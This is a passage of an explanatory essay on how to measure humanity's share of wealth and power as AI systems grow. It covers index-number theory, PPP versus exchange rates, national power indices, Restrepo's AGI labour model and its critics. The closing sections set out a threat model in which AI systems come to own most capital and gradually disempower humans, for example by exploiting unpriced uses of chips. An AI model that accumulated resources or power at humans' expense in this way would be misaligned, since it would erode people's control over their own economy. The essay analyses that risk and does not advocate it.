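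- Ranking: a country that consumes more of every single good than another ranks above it.
- Independence: the ranking of two countries depends only on the prices and quantities in those two.

With at least two goods and at least three countries, no method can meet all four.

The proof shows that any method satisfying continuity, ranking and independence must ignore prices. Independence means that each pair of countries can be compared without looking at the rest. With three or more countries, the method must then use the same rule for every pair, so each country can have a score that depends only on its own prices and quantities.

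Suppose two countries consume exactly the same things at different prices, and the price difference gives one a lower score. By continuity, we can add a little of every good to that country's consumption without closing the gap. It then consumes more of everything than the other country but still ranks below it, which violates the ranking requirement. So prices cannot affect the score.

Van Veelen also shows that any three of the requirements are compatible, which makes it possible to see what each well-known method gives up.

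| Method | How it values goods | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | Each country's own prices, converted into one currency | Ranking |
| Fixed weights | The same weights whatever the prices are | Dependence on prices |
| Geary–Khamis | Average prices across all the countries | Independence |
| EKS | An average of many two-country comparisons | Independence and ranking |

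Continuity is the only one of the four conditions that all of these methods satisfy, so van Veelen has to invent a method that violates only continuity.

He notes that the theorem also applies to years in place of countries. In the two-resource example, current prices can then break the ranking requirement. Suppose we measure wealth in units of land. At the start, humans have 90 units of land and 90 of compute, each worth one unit of land, for a total of 180. Later they have 95 units of land and 300 of compute, but all their compute together is worth only 1.5 units of land, so the total is 96.5. By this calculation humans have lost nearly half their wealth, although they have more of both resources.

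Independence can fail just as easily. When land is priced at 1, AI systems' resources are worth 705 and humans' are worth 395. Suppose a statistician adds a separate economy in which land costs 199, and values land in both economies at the average price of 100. Humans are now ahead by 9,800 to 1,200, even though neither they nor the AI systems have changed in any way.

A comparison between humans and AI systems on a single date involves only two parties, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. But judging whether humanity has kept its share involves four sets of holdings, because each party's holdings must be counted at the start and again later. Measuring a share is also harder than producing the rankings the theorem covers, because it requires a judgement of how much more one party has than another, and any method that gives sensible sizes also gives a ranking.

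Economists have kept looking for the least bad method. In *Aggregation Methods in International Comparisons*, Balk applies ten tests to fifteen methods. In *Multilateral Indices*, Quiggin and van Veelen (2007) discuss an apparent conflict between the theorem and earlier work by Dowrick and Quiggin, who had extended Fisher's index to many countries while keeping a range of its attractive properties.

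For actual countries, the error may be small. *International Comparisons* (2025) calculates upper and lower limits for the true cost of living and checks whether estimates from existing methods fall between them. Estimates from Fisher-GEKS, which extends Fisher's index to many countries, do so more often than those from simpler methods, but the average error is modest in every case examined. This is less reassuring for the humans and AI systems in the example, because the answer depends more on prices when the proportions of resources differ more. Humans hold about 3 units of compute for each unit of land, while AI systems hold 140.

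### China and the United States

The world's two largest economies show how much the choice can matter. A country's GDP is the value of what it produces in a year. To calculate its share of world GDP, statisticians must convert every country's output into one currency.

Economists can convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates, the rates at which banks and traders swap currencies. American GDP was about $30.8 trillion in 2025 and Chinese GDP about $19.5 trillion. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion, so the United States had 26% of the total and China 16.5%.

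The alternative is purchasing-power parity (PPP), a conversion rate at which a basket of goods costs the same in each country. At PPP, China had 19.6% of world GDP in 2025 and the United States had 14.6%, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

| Share of world GDP, 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| At market exchange rates | 16.5% | 26.0% |
| At purchasing-power parity | 19.6% | 14.6% |

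So the US economy is more than 50% larger than China's at market exchange rates, but China's is about a third larger at purchasing-power parity. Projections for 2026 show the same reversal, with the United States at 25.5% and China at 16.8% at market rates, compared with 14.6% and 19.9% at purchasing-power parity.

The gap comes from differences in price levels. The World Bank's *ICP 2021*, which reports on a price survey of 176 economies, explains that comparisons at purchasing-power parity reflect only the volume of what countries produce, while comparisons at market rates also reflect each country's prices. If a haircut costs $30 in Chicago and the equivalent of $10 in Chengdu, the American haircut counts as three times as much output at market rates, but the two count equally at purchasing-power parity.

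Competition between countries does little to close that gap, because few people would travel to China for a haircut. Exchange rates depend on things people trade across borders, such as machines, oil and shares. A haircut has mostly local buyers, like land that its owner can sell only to a neighbour.

China's output is about $41 trillion at purchasing-power parity, or 19.6% of the IMF's $210.3 trillion figure for world output. At market exchange rates it is $19.5 trillion, which implies that Chinese prices were on average a little under half of American ones. American GDP is $30.8 trillion by either method, because purchasing-power parities use American prices as their unit. The United States' share falls from 26% at market rates to 14.6% at purchasing-power parity only because the rest of the world's output adds up to more.

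Countries with high prices generally look larger at market exchange rates than at purchasing-power parities. According to the World Bank, this added nearly sixteen percentage points to high-income economies' share of world GDP in 2021. The Bank also warns that purchasing-power parities are statistical estimates, subject to errors in sampling, measurement and classification. They depend on judgements about, for example, which Chinese flat is comparable to which American one. Market exchange rates, which measure something different, don't require that judgement.

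The IMF uses both methods. It weights countries by GDP at purchasing-power parity when it averages their growth or inflation, and by GDP at market exchange rates when it averages their interest rates. The October edition of its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also repeats its overview of the world economy using weights based on market exchange rates.

Neither market exchange rates nor purchasing-power parity can replace the other, because how much influence a government's money buys depends on where it is spent. If China buys foreign chip-making machines, it pays the foreign price, so the market exchange rate determines how many it can afford. If it hires Chinese engineers to design its own machines, it pays Chinese wages, so purchasing-power parity gives a better idea of how much work it can get for its money.

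## Combining resources that have no common price

Votes, armies and legal authority mostly have no prices, unlike the American and Chinese haircuts. Citizens cannot lawfully sell their votes, generals their divisions, or judges their rulings. Anyone who includes these things in humanity's share therefore has to choose weights for them.

### Baldwin's argument

The political scientist David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), thinks the lack of a common price is a fact about politics rather than a gap in the data. He uses "power" broadly, for any case in which A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. On this view, a claim about power is incomplete until it specifies its *domain* (whom A influences) and its *scope* (what A gets them to do).

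Commentators in the 1970s were puzzled that the United States, supposedly the greatest power in the world, could fail in Vietnam. Many concluded that it had the resources but lacked the skill or the will to use them. Baldwin thinks they had counted resources suited to a different task. He compares such a country to a card player who had "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Planes loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack without helping to win over the population of a distant country.

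He also dislikes explaining failures by a lack of skill or will, because then no estimate can be refuted. An analyst can always blame a failure on timid or clumsy leaders, however foolish the list of resources was.

Money makes it easier for economists to combine different resources. Someone who owns an oil field but would rather have a factory can sell the field and buy a factory. A country that can deter a nuclear attack has no similar way to turn that ability into leadership of the world's poorer countries. A resource is *fungible* to the extent that its holder can use it for many purposes or exchange it for other resources. Baldwin says no political resource is nearly as fungible as money.

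Some political resources help in one setting and hurt in another. Nuclear weapons can deter an attack, but owning them makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected UN secretary-general. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would lose. A single weight for nuclear weapons can't be right for both deterrence and elections, because it would have to be positive for one and negative for the other.

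Baldwin therefore calls the lack of a common denominator "a real-world constraint to be lived with". He points out that economists were simply luckier than political scientists, because they had money to add things up with and didn't have to invent it for that purpose. He recommends describing how power is distributed on each important kind of issue instead of trying to rank power overall. Applied to humanity's share, his advice would produce a separate share for each kind of issue, with no total.

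The natural reply is that people do exchange political resources, though badly. A rich party can hire soldiers or pay for an election campaign, and a government can tax or confiscate wealth. The social scientists Karl Deutsch and Talcott Parsons took the comparison with money seriously enough to treat politics as exchange. Baldwin accepts that money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises are useful in most situations. He disagrees with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who also doubted that power was very fungible, mainly about the burden of proof. Keohane and Nye began with theories that assume power is fungible and looked for exceptions, while Baldwin would assume that a resource works only in particular situations until someone shows otherwise.

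Limited exchange between two resources can sometimes show whether humanity has kept its share, even if it doesn't set a single price. Suppose that in the two-resource example a party can trade one unit of land for 5 units of compute, but must give 50 units of compute to get one unit of land. A unit of land is then worth at least 5 units of compute, because its holder can always convert it, and at most 50, because anyone can get another for that amount. This puts humanity's share between 52% and 84%. Humans would have kept their 90% only if a unit of land were worth at least 120 units of compute, so they have lost some of their share at any value in the range. A range of 50 to 500 would include 120, so it wouldn't show whether they had lost any.

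### What a formula assumes about substitution

For votes and armies, nobody knows even such rough limits. The usual solution is a *composite index*, which averages several indicators using weights its designers choose. They first put the indicators on a common scale, for example by turning each into a percentage of the world total. In the two-resource example, humans end with 95% of the land and 30% of the compute, and the plain average is 62.5%.

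Equal weights imply an exchange rate, even though they sound neutral. At the start, there are 100 units each of land and compute, so giving the two totals equal weight makes a unit of land worth one unit of compute. The later world has 100 units of land and 1,000 of compute, so the same rule makes a unit of land worth 10 units of compute. Land becomes ten times as valuable relative to compute just because somebody built more compute.

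With unequal weights, humans keep their 90% only if compute counts for at most one thirteenth (7.7%) of the total. The threshold was the same with market prices, but here whoever builds the index chooses the weight.

An average also treats the two resources as perfect substitutes. A party with no land at all could make up for it with enough compute, and the last unit of land would be as easy to replace as the first. If that seems wrong, we can multiply the holdings instead:

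influence = land^a × compute^(1 − a)

With equal exponents, a is one half:

human influence = √(95 × 300) = 169

AI influence = √(5 × 700) = 59

human share = 169 ÷ (169 + 59) = 74%

The exponents add up to one so that a party with twice as much of everything has twice the influence. If each exponent were one instead, the formula would favour the larger party, and humans would start with 98.8% of the influence while holding 90% of both resources.

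Multiplication makes a resource harder to replace as it becomes scarcer. By this formula, one more unit of land is worth about 3 units of compute to humans, who have plenty of land, and 140 to the AI systems, which have hardly any. In a working market, humans and the AI systems would trade until those two figures were equal. Humans keep their 90% as long as compute's exponent is below about 0.2, a looser condition than the 7.7% limit for the average.

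If we multiply a party's shares of different resources, a party that has none of one resource gets a score of zero, however much it has of the others. AI systems have no votes, so multiplying the shares of votes, land and compute gives humans 100% of all influence, while averaging them gives humans 75%. Multiplying would still give humans 100% if AI systems held nearly all the compute.

Sometimes two resources are useful only in a fixed proportion, as with left and right shoes. Suppose each unit of land needs exactly 10 units of compute, which matches the later world's totals of 100 units of land and 1,000 of compute, and the parties cannot trade. Humans can equip 30 units of land with their 300 units of compute, which leaves their other 65 units of land unused. The AI systems have enough compute for 70 units of land but have only 5, so 650 of their 700 units of compute are unused. The human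 share of equipped land is 30 ÷ 35, or 86%.

The result in this example depends heavily on the ban on trade. Together, the two parties own enough for 100 complete sets, but separately they can assemble only 35. If they could trade, they could make another 65 sets and divide them, and humans could end up with anything from 30% to 95% of the total, depending on how well each side bargained. The result also depends on the proportion of compute to land in each set. If each unit of land needed 100 units of compute, humans could equip 3 units of land and the AI systems 5, for a human share of 37.5%.

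At the other extreme, one resource may be enough to win a contest by itself. We could then count only the larger of each party's two shares, which is 95 for humans and 70 for the AI systems. Here are all four formulas, applied to the parties' percentages of the world's land and compute:

| Formula | Humans | AI systems | Human share | Can one resource replace the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 95 | 70 | 58% | Either is enough alone |
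| Equal-weight average | 62.5 | 37.5 | 62.5% | Yes, at a constant rate |
| Multiplication with equal exponents | 53 | 19 | 74% | Yes, but less easily as one runs short |
| Smaller of the two | 30 | 5 | 86% | No |

Economists measure this last property by the *elasticity of substitution*, which is infinite for the average, one for multiplication and zero for fixed proportions. In this example, the human share is larger when substitution is harder, because the AI systems' holdings are more lopsided than the humans' holdings. All four formulas give humans 90% at the start, when each party holds the same percentage of both resources, and a smaller share later.

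The United Nations Development Programme switched from one of these formulas to another in 2010 for its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Until then the index was an ordinary average, so a country could make up for poor schooling with a high income at a constant rate. The programme then began multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root, which penalises countries that do badly on one of them.

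Before choosing a formula, anyone building an index has to decide which resources to include. If they count compute once as chips and again as the electricity the chips use, and AI systems have 70% of each, the plain average gives humans 52%. Compute then makes up two thirds of the index, even though the average still weights every entry equally.

### Experience with national power

Political scientists have been building indices of this kind for decades to test theories of war. Balance-of-power theory predicts that countries of roughly equal power are more likely to stay at peace. Power transition theory predicts that such countries are more likely to fight, and that rising challengers make war more likely (*The Balance of Power and War*). To test either theory, researchers need to know which countries are equally powerful. Lind (2024) still finds considerable disagreement about how to define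 and measure power, and about how much of it makes a country a great power. She notes that these arguments are often part of policy disputes, such as whether the United States should arm Ukraine and Israel or concentrate on Asia.

Baldwin's main target was a formula by Ray Cline, a former senior official at the CIA and the State Department:

perceived power = (population and territory + economic capability + military capability) × (strategic purpose + national will)

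Cline applied his formula to forty countries and gave the United States 35 units and the Soviet Union 67.5. He scored American strategy at 0.3 and Soviet strategy at 0.8 because he gave high marks to countries with clear plans for expansion. If both countries had scored 0.5 for will, the sum of strategy and will would have been 0.8 for the United States and 1.3 for the Soviet Union. Even with equal populations, economies and armies, the Soviet Union would then have scored over 60% higher. Baldwin objects that Cline discusses strategy only after assigning weights to everything else, although nobody can tell what a tank or a province is worth without knowing what its owner is trying to do.

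The standard academic measure avoids such judgements. The Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, comes from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars since 1816. It is the plain average of a country's share of six world totals:

- total population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- military personnel
- military expenditure

City dwellers appear in two of the index's six measures, so they are counted twice. Steel production gets as much weight as military spending. China makes more than half of the world's steel, which alone gives it more than 8% of the world's capability by the index's measure.

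Because every component is a share, adding a country can change how two others compare. Suppose A has 60 people and makes 40 tonnes of steel, while B has 40 people and makes 60 tonnes. Each averages a 50% share. Then a third country joins that makes 100 tonnes of steel and has a negligible population. A still has 60% of the people but now makes 20% of the steel, so its average falls to 40%, while B's falls to 35%. A now ranks above B although neither has changed. Van Veelen's theorem describes this failure of independence for prices.

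Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) makes a more basic objection, that population and GDP are gross figures, whereas a country's power depends on its net resources, meaning its assets minus its liabilities. A large population produces a lot but also consumes a lot, and its government has to feed, police and defend it before spending anything on influence abroad. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of his book on American power, explains that Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. He treats GDP per person as a rough guide to how efficiently a country turns its resources into military strength.

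Beckley's comparison of China with Britain in the nineteenth century shows why this matters. China had the larger economy and many times as many people. Britain nevertheless defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42 and, together with France, in the Second, and forced it to open ports and give up Hong Kong. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for 1870, in 1990 dollars, show how far the verdict depends on the measure:

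| Measure, 1870 | China | Britain | Britain's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 358 million | 31 million | 8% |
| GDP | $190 billion | $100 billion | 35% |
| GDP left after $400 a person for subsistence | $47 billion | $88 billion | 65% |
| GDP × GDP per person (China = 100) | 100 | 318 | 76% |

The third row is a simple version of *surplus domestic product*, another measure that political scientists use. Both this measure and Beckley's put Britain well ahead. But with Maddison's figures for 1820, Beckley's measure still puts China ahead by more than two to one, only 22 years before Britain won the First Opium War. The victory is also poor evidence that Britain could have governed China's interior, because Britain won by sending warships against the coast.

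Beckley's measure multiplies GDP by GDP per person, which equals GDP squared divided by population. It is a multiplication formula with an exponent of 2 on output and −1 on population. If a country's population doubles while its output stays the same, its CINC score rises and its score on Beckley's measure halves. Because extra people count as an asset in only one of the two indices, no adjustment of positive weights could reconcile them.

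Applying Beckley's measure to humans and AI systems would also bring back the problem of counting individuals. An AI developer could cut the measured power of its systems by running twice as many copies to do the same work. Merging unlike groups can also lower the score. On the 1870 figures, China and Britain combined into one country would have scored about a third less than Britain alone.

Neither index is much use if it cannot predict what countries can actually achieve. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested CINC on militarised disputes, in which one country threatens, displays or uses force against another. Researchers usually compare the two sides by the *capability ratio*, which has the same form as humanity's share:

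capability ratio = A's CINC score ÷ (A's CINC score + B's CINC score)

Carroll and Kenkel found that the capability ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how disputes ended. They then used the same data to train a machine-learning model that combined the predictions of several methods. The model took each component as a separate input instead of starting from their average, so it could learn how much each one mattered and in what combinations. It predicted outcomes roughly ten times better than the ratio did.

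Both measures used the same data, so a good part of CINC's weakness must come from its formula rather than from what it counts. But a tenfold improvement on predictions barely better than guessing may still leave many disputes hard to predict.

The choice of measure also affected what researchers concluded about war. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 analysis by Reed and colleagues with the new scores. Contrary to the original conclusions, conflict was always most likely when the country that benefited least from the existing arrangement was much more powerful than the other. In 18 other studies that controlled for power, replacing the old measure usually made the models fit better, including on data not used to fit them.

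The new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, describes the likely outcome when two particular countries clash. This is fairly close to what Baldwin recommended, since it specifies both the parties and the kind of contest. But it doesn't give each country an amount of power that could be added up to calculate shares of a world total. Fitting weights this way also requires a long record of past contests, which exists for countries but not for humans and AI systems.

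### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose a composite index for AI in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, but have not yet calculated it. The index would track power among academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It leaves out AI systems because it concerns the people and organisations that shape AI. It could therefore register a shift of power from universities to technology companies, but not one from humans to AI.

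Like Baldwin, Kim and colleagues treat power as a relation between two parties. They build on the work of the political scientist Robert Dahl and describe A's power over B along six dimensions:

| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can draw on | A company's data and money |
| Means | How A uses them on B | A government passes a law |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | A user's political beliefs |
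| Degree | How far A changes the probability of each action | How much likelier a company is to publish its safety tests |
| Cost to A | What it costs A to exert the influence | The cost of a lobbying campaign |
| Cost to B | What it costs B to comply | The cost of redesigning a product |

A seventh dimension, *domain*, is the number or importance of the parties that A can influence. Land and compute, from the earlier examples, would both be bases, so each of the four formulas in the earlier table combined items from a single row of this table.

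The index would contain a separate entry for each direction of influence. In the same year, a government might gain power over technology companies by passing a licensing law, while the companies gain power over the government by becoming its main source of technical advice. Baldwin had argued in general that A's power over B and B's power over A can grow together. A share is then harder to define, because the parties are no longer dividing a fixed total.

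Kim and colleagues call it futile to look for one absolute measure of a party's power over everyone else, and they warn that the dimensions may not be comparable with one another. Their framework still lets users either compare parties one dimension at a time or add the dimensions up. They want the published index to include an overall profile of each group, scores for each pair and a written report.

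One of their two reasons for having an index is democratic. A society that relies on checks and balances needs to notice when one group is becoming dominant, and people can contest a shift in power more easily once somebody has documented it. The Varieties of Democracy project already does something similar by measuring how democratic each country is and how that changes.

Their other reason is that officials and journalists notice simple numbers. The Human Development Index helped broaden debate about development beyond income. American competition authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, to judge how concentrated a market is. Kim and colleagues hope that policymakers could similarly use their index to see where imbalances are worst and whether an intervention has worked. They don't want to reduce the index to zero, because a government,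 for instance, ought to have more power than a company to make regulations.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index is a weaker comparison than the Human Development Index because it combines shares of one thing, usually sales in dollars, and so doesn't require putting a dollar value on a law or a reputation. The Human Development Index combines measures that have no common unit, so its publishers had to choose weights and a formula, and they later changed the formula.

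Kim and colleagues do not set weights for their own index. They follow the ten steps in a handbook on composite indicators from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their paper deals with the first step, the theoretical framework, and weighting and aggregation are the sixth. To choose the dimensions and indicators, they recommend a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. The organisers would recruit experts from all four groups and repeat the rounds until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity is meant to keep prominent experts from swaying the rest, which is a particular risk when the participants themselves have unequal power.

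Experts could give stable answers and still disagree with each other. Suppose a panel used this method to choose a weight for compute in the two-resource example, and half of the experts settled on 5% and the other half on 15%. The average weight of 10% gives a human share of 88.5%, so the panel's index would show a fall from 90%, even though half of its members chose a weight that shows a gain, to nearly 92%.

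## Keeping wealth while losing compute

Humans could stay rich while losing compute in two ways. AI systems might come to own most of the world's chips while humans keep the land, the mines and the houses, as in the two-resource example. Or humans might own every chip and still do very little of the world's thinking, because AI systems running on those chips do the rest.

AI systems could own most of the chips only if the law let them hold property or nobody could take the chips back. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses giving AI agents many of the rights of adult humans, including the rights to own themselves and to make contracts. AI systems would also need their own earnings to buy chips. Humans would keep their land only if AI systems respected human titles to it.

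Less has to change for humans to own the chips but do little of the thinking. AI systems would have to become able to do almost any job, and compute would have to grow far beyond what human brains can supply, but property law could stay much as it is. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen to wages and incomes in such an economy.

### Work and compute in Restrepo's model

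Restrepo, an economist at Yale, divides the economy's work into tasks. People can do a task themselves, or computers can do it at some cost in compute:

work done on a task = human labour + (compute ÷ α)

Here α is the compute it takes to match one unit of human labour on that task. If nobody knows how to automate the task, α is infinite.

His first premise is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means that α becomes finite for every task. This includes physical work, which computers can do by controlling machines, and even therapy, where he thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. A system that knew its patient perfectly and never got tired might need a lot of compute, but he doubts that people would insist on a human instead. Even when computers can do a task, it may be better to leave it to people and use the compute elsewhere. His second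 premise is that the world's compute keeps growing without limit.

He then separates *bottleneck* work from *supplementary* work. A task is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless people or computers do ever more of it, or it becomes ever more valuable. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. A task is supplementary if output can grow forever while the amount of it done stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

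As compute grows, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work. Suppose computers make steel and only people drive the lorries that deliver it. More compute means more steel, but the number of drivers stays the same, so at some point an extra unit of compute is worth more driving a lorry than making steel. Restrepo argues that this is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, on which trading partners gain by specialising in what they do relatively well. When one partner has far more resources than the other, he explains, it ends up producing both goods.

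Once computers do some of every bottleneck task, a worker is worth the compute that they save. If replacing a driver would take 5 units of compute, hiring that driver raises output by as much as 5 more units of compute would. People and computers then simply add up:

output = A × (computers' compute + human-equivalent compute)

*Human-equivalent compute* is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output of one unit of compute. The formula describes an economy in which every task is a bottleneck. Supplementary work that people still do adds a separate term. This work is always worth less than the compute needed to replace it, because otherwise someone would automate it.

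In a competitive market, workers earn what they add to output:

wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker

Before AGI, a better-equipped worker usually produces more, so investment in machines tends to raise wages. In the additive economy, a new computer adds its own output and leaves the driver's contribution unchanged. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and people in supplementary jobs earn even less than the formula gives.

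Wages don't fall to zero, because compute used to replace a worker can't be used for something else. Restrepo proves that workers as a whole earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He reasons that some of them could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If a competitive economy doesn't move them there, their work where they are must be worth at least as much. This argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would also need land, and it would have to bid against the AGI economy for it.

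Labour's share of income falls all the same, because total output keeps growing:

labour's share ≤ human-equivalent compute ÷ (computers' compute + human-equivalent compute)

Suppose replacing every worker would take 100 units of compute, and A is 1. Total wages then stay at 100 however much compute the world has.

| | 100 units of compute | 9,900 units of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 200 | 10,000 |
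| Wages | 100 | 100 |
| Income from compute | 100 | 9,900 |
| Labour's share of income | 50% | 1% |
| Human share of income if humans own the compute | 100% | 100% |
| Human share of income if AI systems own the compute | 50% | 1% |

In Restrepo's model, the income from compute goes to whoever owns it, and he writes as though people own it. On that assumption, humanity's wealth share stays at 100% while labour's share goes to zero. The title of his paper refers to how little the economy would then depend on human work. If half the workers in the example stopped working, output would fall by 25% with 100 units of compute but by only 0.5% with 9,900.

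The last two rows use the same technology and wages. They differ only in who legally owns the chips, which the model takes as given.

### Comparing chips with brains

To estimate how far labour's share could fall, Restrepo uses the number of operations a human brain performs per second as a stand-in for the compute needed to replace a person. He gives a range of 10^15 to 10^18, though elsewhere in the paper the range starts at 10^16. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and the long-run ceiling at around 10^54. With 8 billion people, his figures give:

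| | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| All human brains together | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^27 |
| Human part of the total, with computers at 10^21 | 99.99% | 99.99999% |
| Doublings of compute from 10^21 until the two are equal | 13 | 23 |
| Human part of the total, with computers at 10^54 | 8 × 10^−30 | 8 × 10^−27 |

The two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, which is about ten doublings. If compute doubled every year, computers would match all human brains combined ten years later on the high estimate than on the low one. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007. At that pace, the difference would be 27 years.

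Some of those doublings have already happened. Restrepo's 10^21 comes from an estimate for early 2023. In January 2026, Epoch AI counted chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. One H100 does roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in AI work, so these chips can do about 1.5 × 10^22. That leaves about 9 doublings on the low estimate of the brain's computing power and 19 on the high one.

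After computers match brains, only seven more doublings take the limit on labour's share from 50% to less than 1%. So in this model, the uncertainty about the brain greatly affects when labour's share collapses but hardly affects whether it does.

A brain's operations are only a rough guide to the compute that an AI system would need for the same work. If AI systems needed a thousand times as much as a brain, parity would come ten doublings later. Better algorithms would bring parity forward even if nobody built another chip. The limit applies only once computers do all the bottleneck work. Today the limit would allow labour to receive nearly all income, but American workers receive about 60%. This is partly because the real economy also pays the owners of buildings and machines, which Restrepo leaves out.

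A third kind of compute share counts human brains as compute. Humans could own and direct every chip while their brains do less than 1% of all computation.

### Objections to the model

In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace every kind of human work. People watch athletes partly because the athletes are human, so a faster robot would not be a substitute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian think Restrepo's model survives this objection, because output can grow without limit as long as computers can do *enough* of the tasks, and a sport that stays human need not limit the production of steel or energy.

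A more serious difficulty is that as people get richer, they tend to spend a larger part of their income on things such as healthcare, education and entertainment. In the model, an economy with twice as much of every input is simply twice as well off. If rich people also insisted on human nurses and teachers, labour's share might settle well above zero. Some people may also want to keep working because they enjoy it, which would be a reason not to automate their jobs.

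Scarce materials could slow growth no matter what computers can do. Rare earth minerals, for instance, don't become plentiful just because labour does. Scarcity wouldn't necessarily help workers, since the extra income could go to whoever owned the mines.

Thompson and colleagues are also less confident that workers will gain. Restrepo compares a world without automation to one with full automation, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and so have more to lose. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. Workers might then be paid less than they add to output, and all of Restrepo's conclusions about wages depend on their being paid that full amount.

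Thompson and colleagues' last objection is that Restrepo assumes compute will grow without explaining who will pay for it. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If efficiency gains stop, spending will have to rise in proportion to compute. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people will remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year.

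The economist Brian Albrecht considers the problem of paying for compute in terms of the return investors need. His *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) distinguishes a falling labour share from one that reaches zero. For labour's share to reach zero while workers still earn something, capital has to grow without limit, so investors must always find it worthwhile to add more.

That condition is hard for chips to meet because they lose value quickly. Suppose a $10,000 chip loses 30% of its value in a year and investors want a 4% return on top. The chip has to earn about $3,400 a year, and if new chips earn less than that, investors will stop adding to the stock. In Restrepo's model, the income from a unit of compute settles at A instead of falling to zero, so growth can continue forever if A is high enough to cover these costs. His premises don't determine whether it is.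 Albrecht thinks capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% and stay there.

(He also says that labour would become worthless if machines could replace it perfectly. Restrepo's wage formula gives a different answer, because the machine that replaces a worker could have been doing something else.)

### Whether owners keep their share

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the simplest argument that the chips will stay in human hands. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, and everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, then everyone earns the same return on their capital, so nobody's share changes.

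Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the existing owners to do even better. The French economist Thomas Piketty had argued that the rich tend to pull further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them. As the rich accumulated capital, each piece of it therefore earned less, while wages rose. Once robots can use the tools, this correction stops working. Nearly everything would then eventually belong to those who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs.

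Humanity's share of wealth reveals almost nothing about inequality among people. It would still be 100% if a few families owned all the world's compute and everyone else owned ageing houses. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded stock that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Homes make up about half of the wealth of that poorer group, and a house contributes nothing to making chips or robots.

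Governments could spread the gains without changing that figure. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A universal basic income gives people cash, but they can influence the companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state a shareholder's vote. Universal basic capital gives citizens their own shares, and in an extreme version each citizen gets a switch that can turn off some of the machines, much as workers can go on strike today. All four would leave humanity's wealth share at 100% if AI systems owned nothing.

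Beren Millidge thinks AIs will come to own nearly everything, even if humans start with all the capital and nobody uses force. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, and they were well placed to make the huge investments that industry needed. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor or irrelevant, violently in many countries but peacefully in others.

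He thinks aristocrats lost their position partly because capital changed. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and most of the profits went to new companies. An aristocrat who wanted a share in all of these companies would have had trouble buying it, since many industrialists began with a small loan for one factory and paid for the next out of profits. Investors have the same difficulty today, because an index fund holds large established companies and nobody can buy a share in every start-up.

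Landlords also didn't know how much rent to charge factories. They knew what a field would yield, so they could set a farmer's rent high enough to take nearly all the surplus, but they had no idea how much a factory on the same field might earn. If a landlord asked for £100 and the factory made £300 before rent, the industrialist kept £200 and could build another factory.

AI systems would also need this gap in knowledge before they could start buying chips. In Restrepo's model, an AI system that owned itself and rented its compute would produce A from each unit and pay A in rent, so it would never save anything. It could accumulate wealth only if it knew of a use for the chips that their owners had not priced in. Millidge argues that owners will often miss such uses, because nobody can predict the value of new technologies well.

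He adds that even a small loss compounds. If 1% of new value goes to AI systems in each round of growth, those systems earn returns on it in the next round and also take another 1% of what humans make. He concludes that humans need to capture 100% of the gains to keep their share.

Although the decline never stops, its speed depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose humans start with everything, all capital grows at the same rate, and AI systems keep a fraction l of the growth on human capital as well as all the growth on their own. Then:

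human share = (growth of the whole economy)^(−l)

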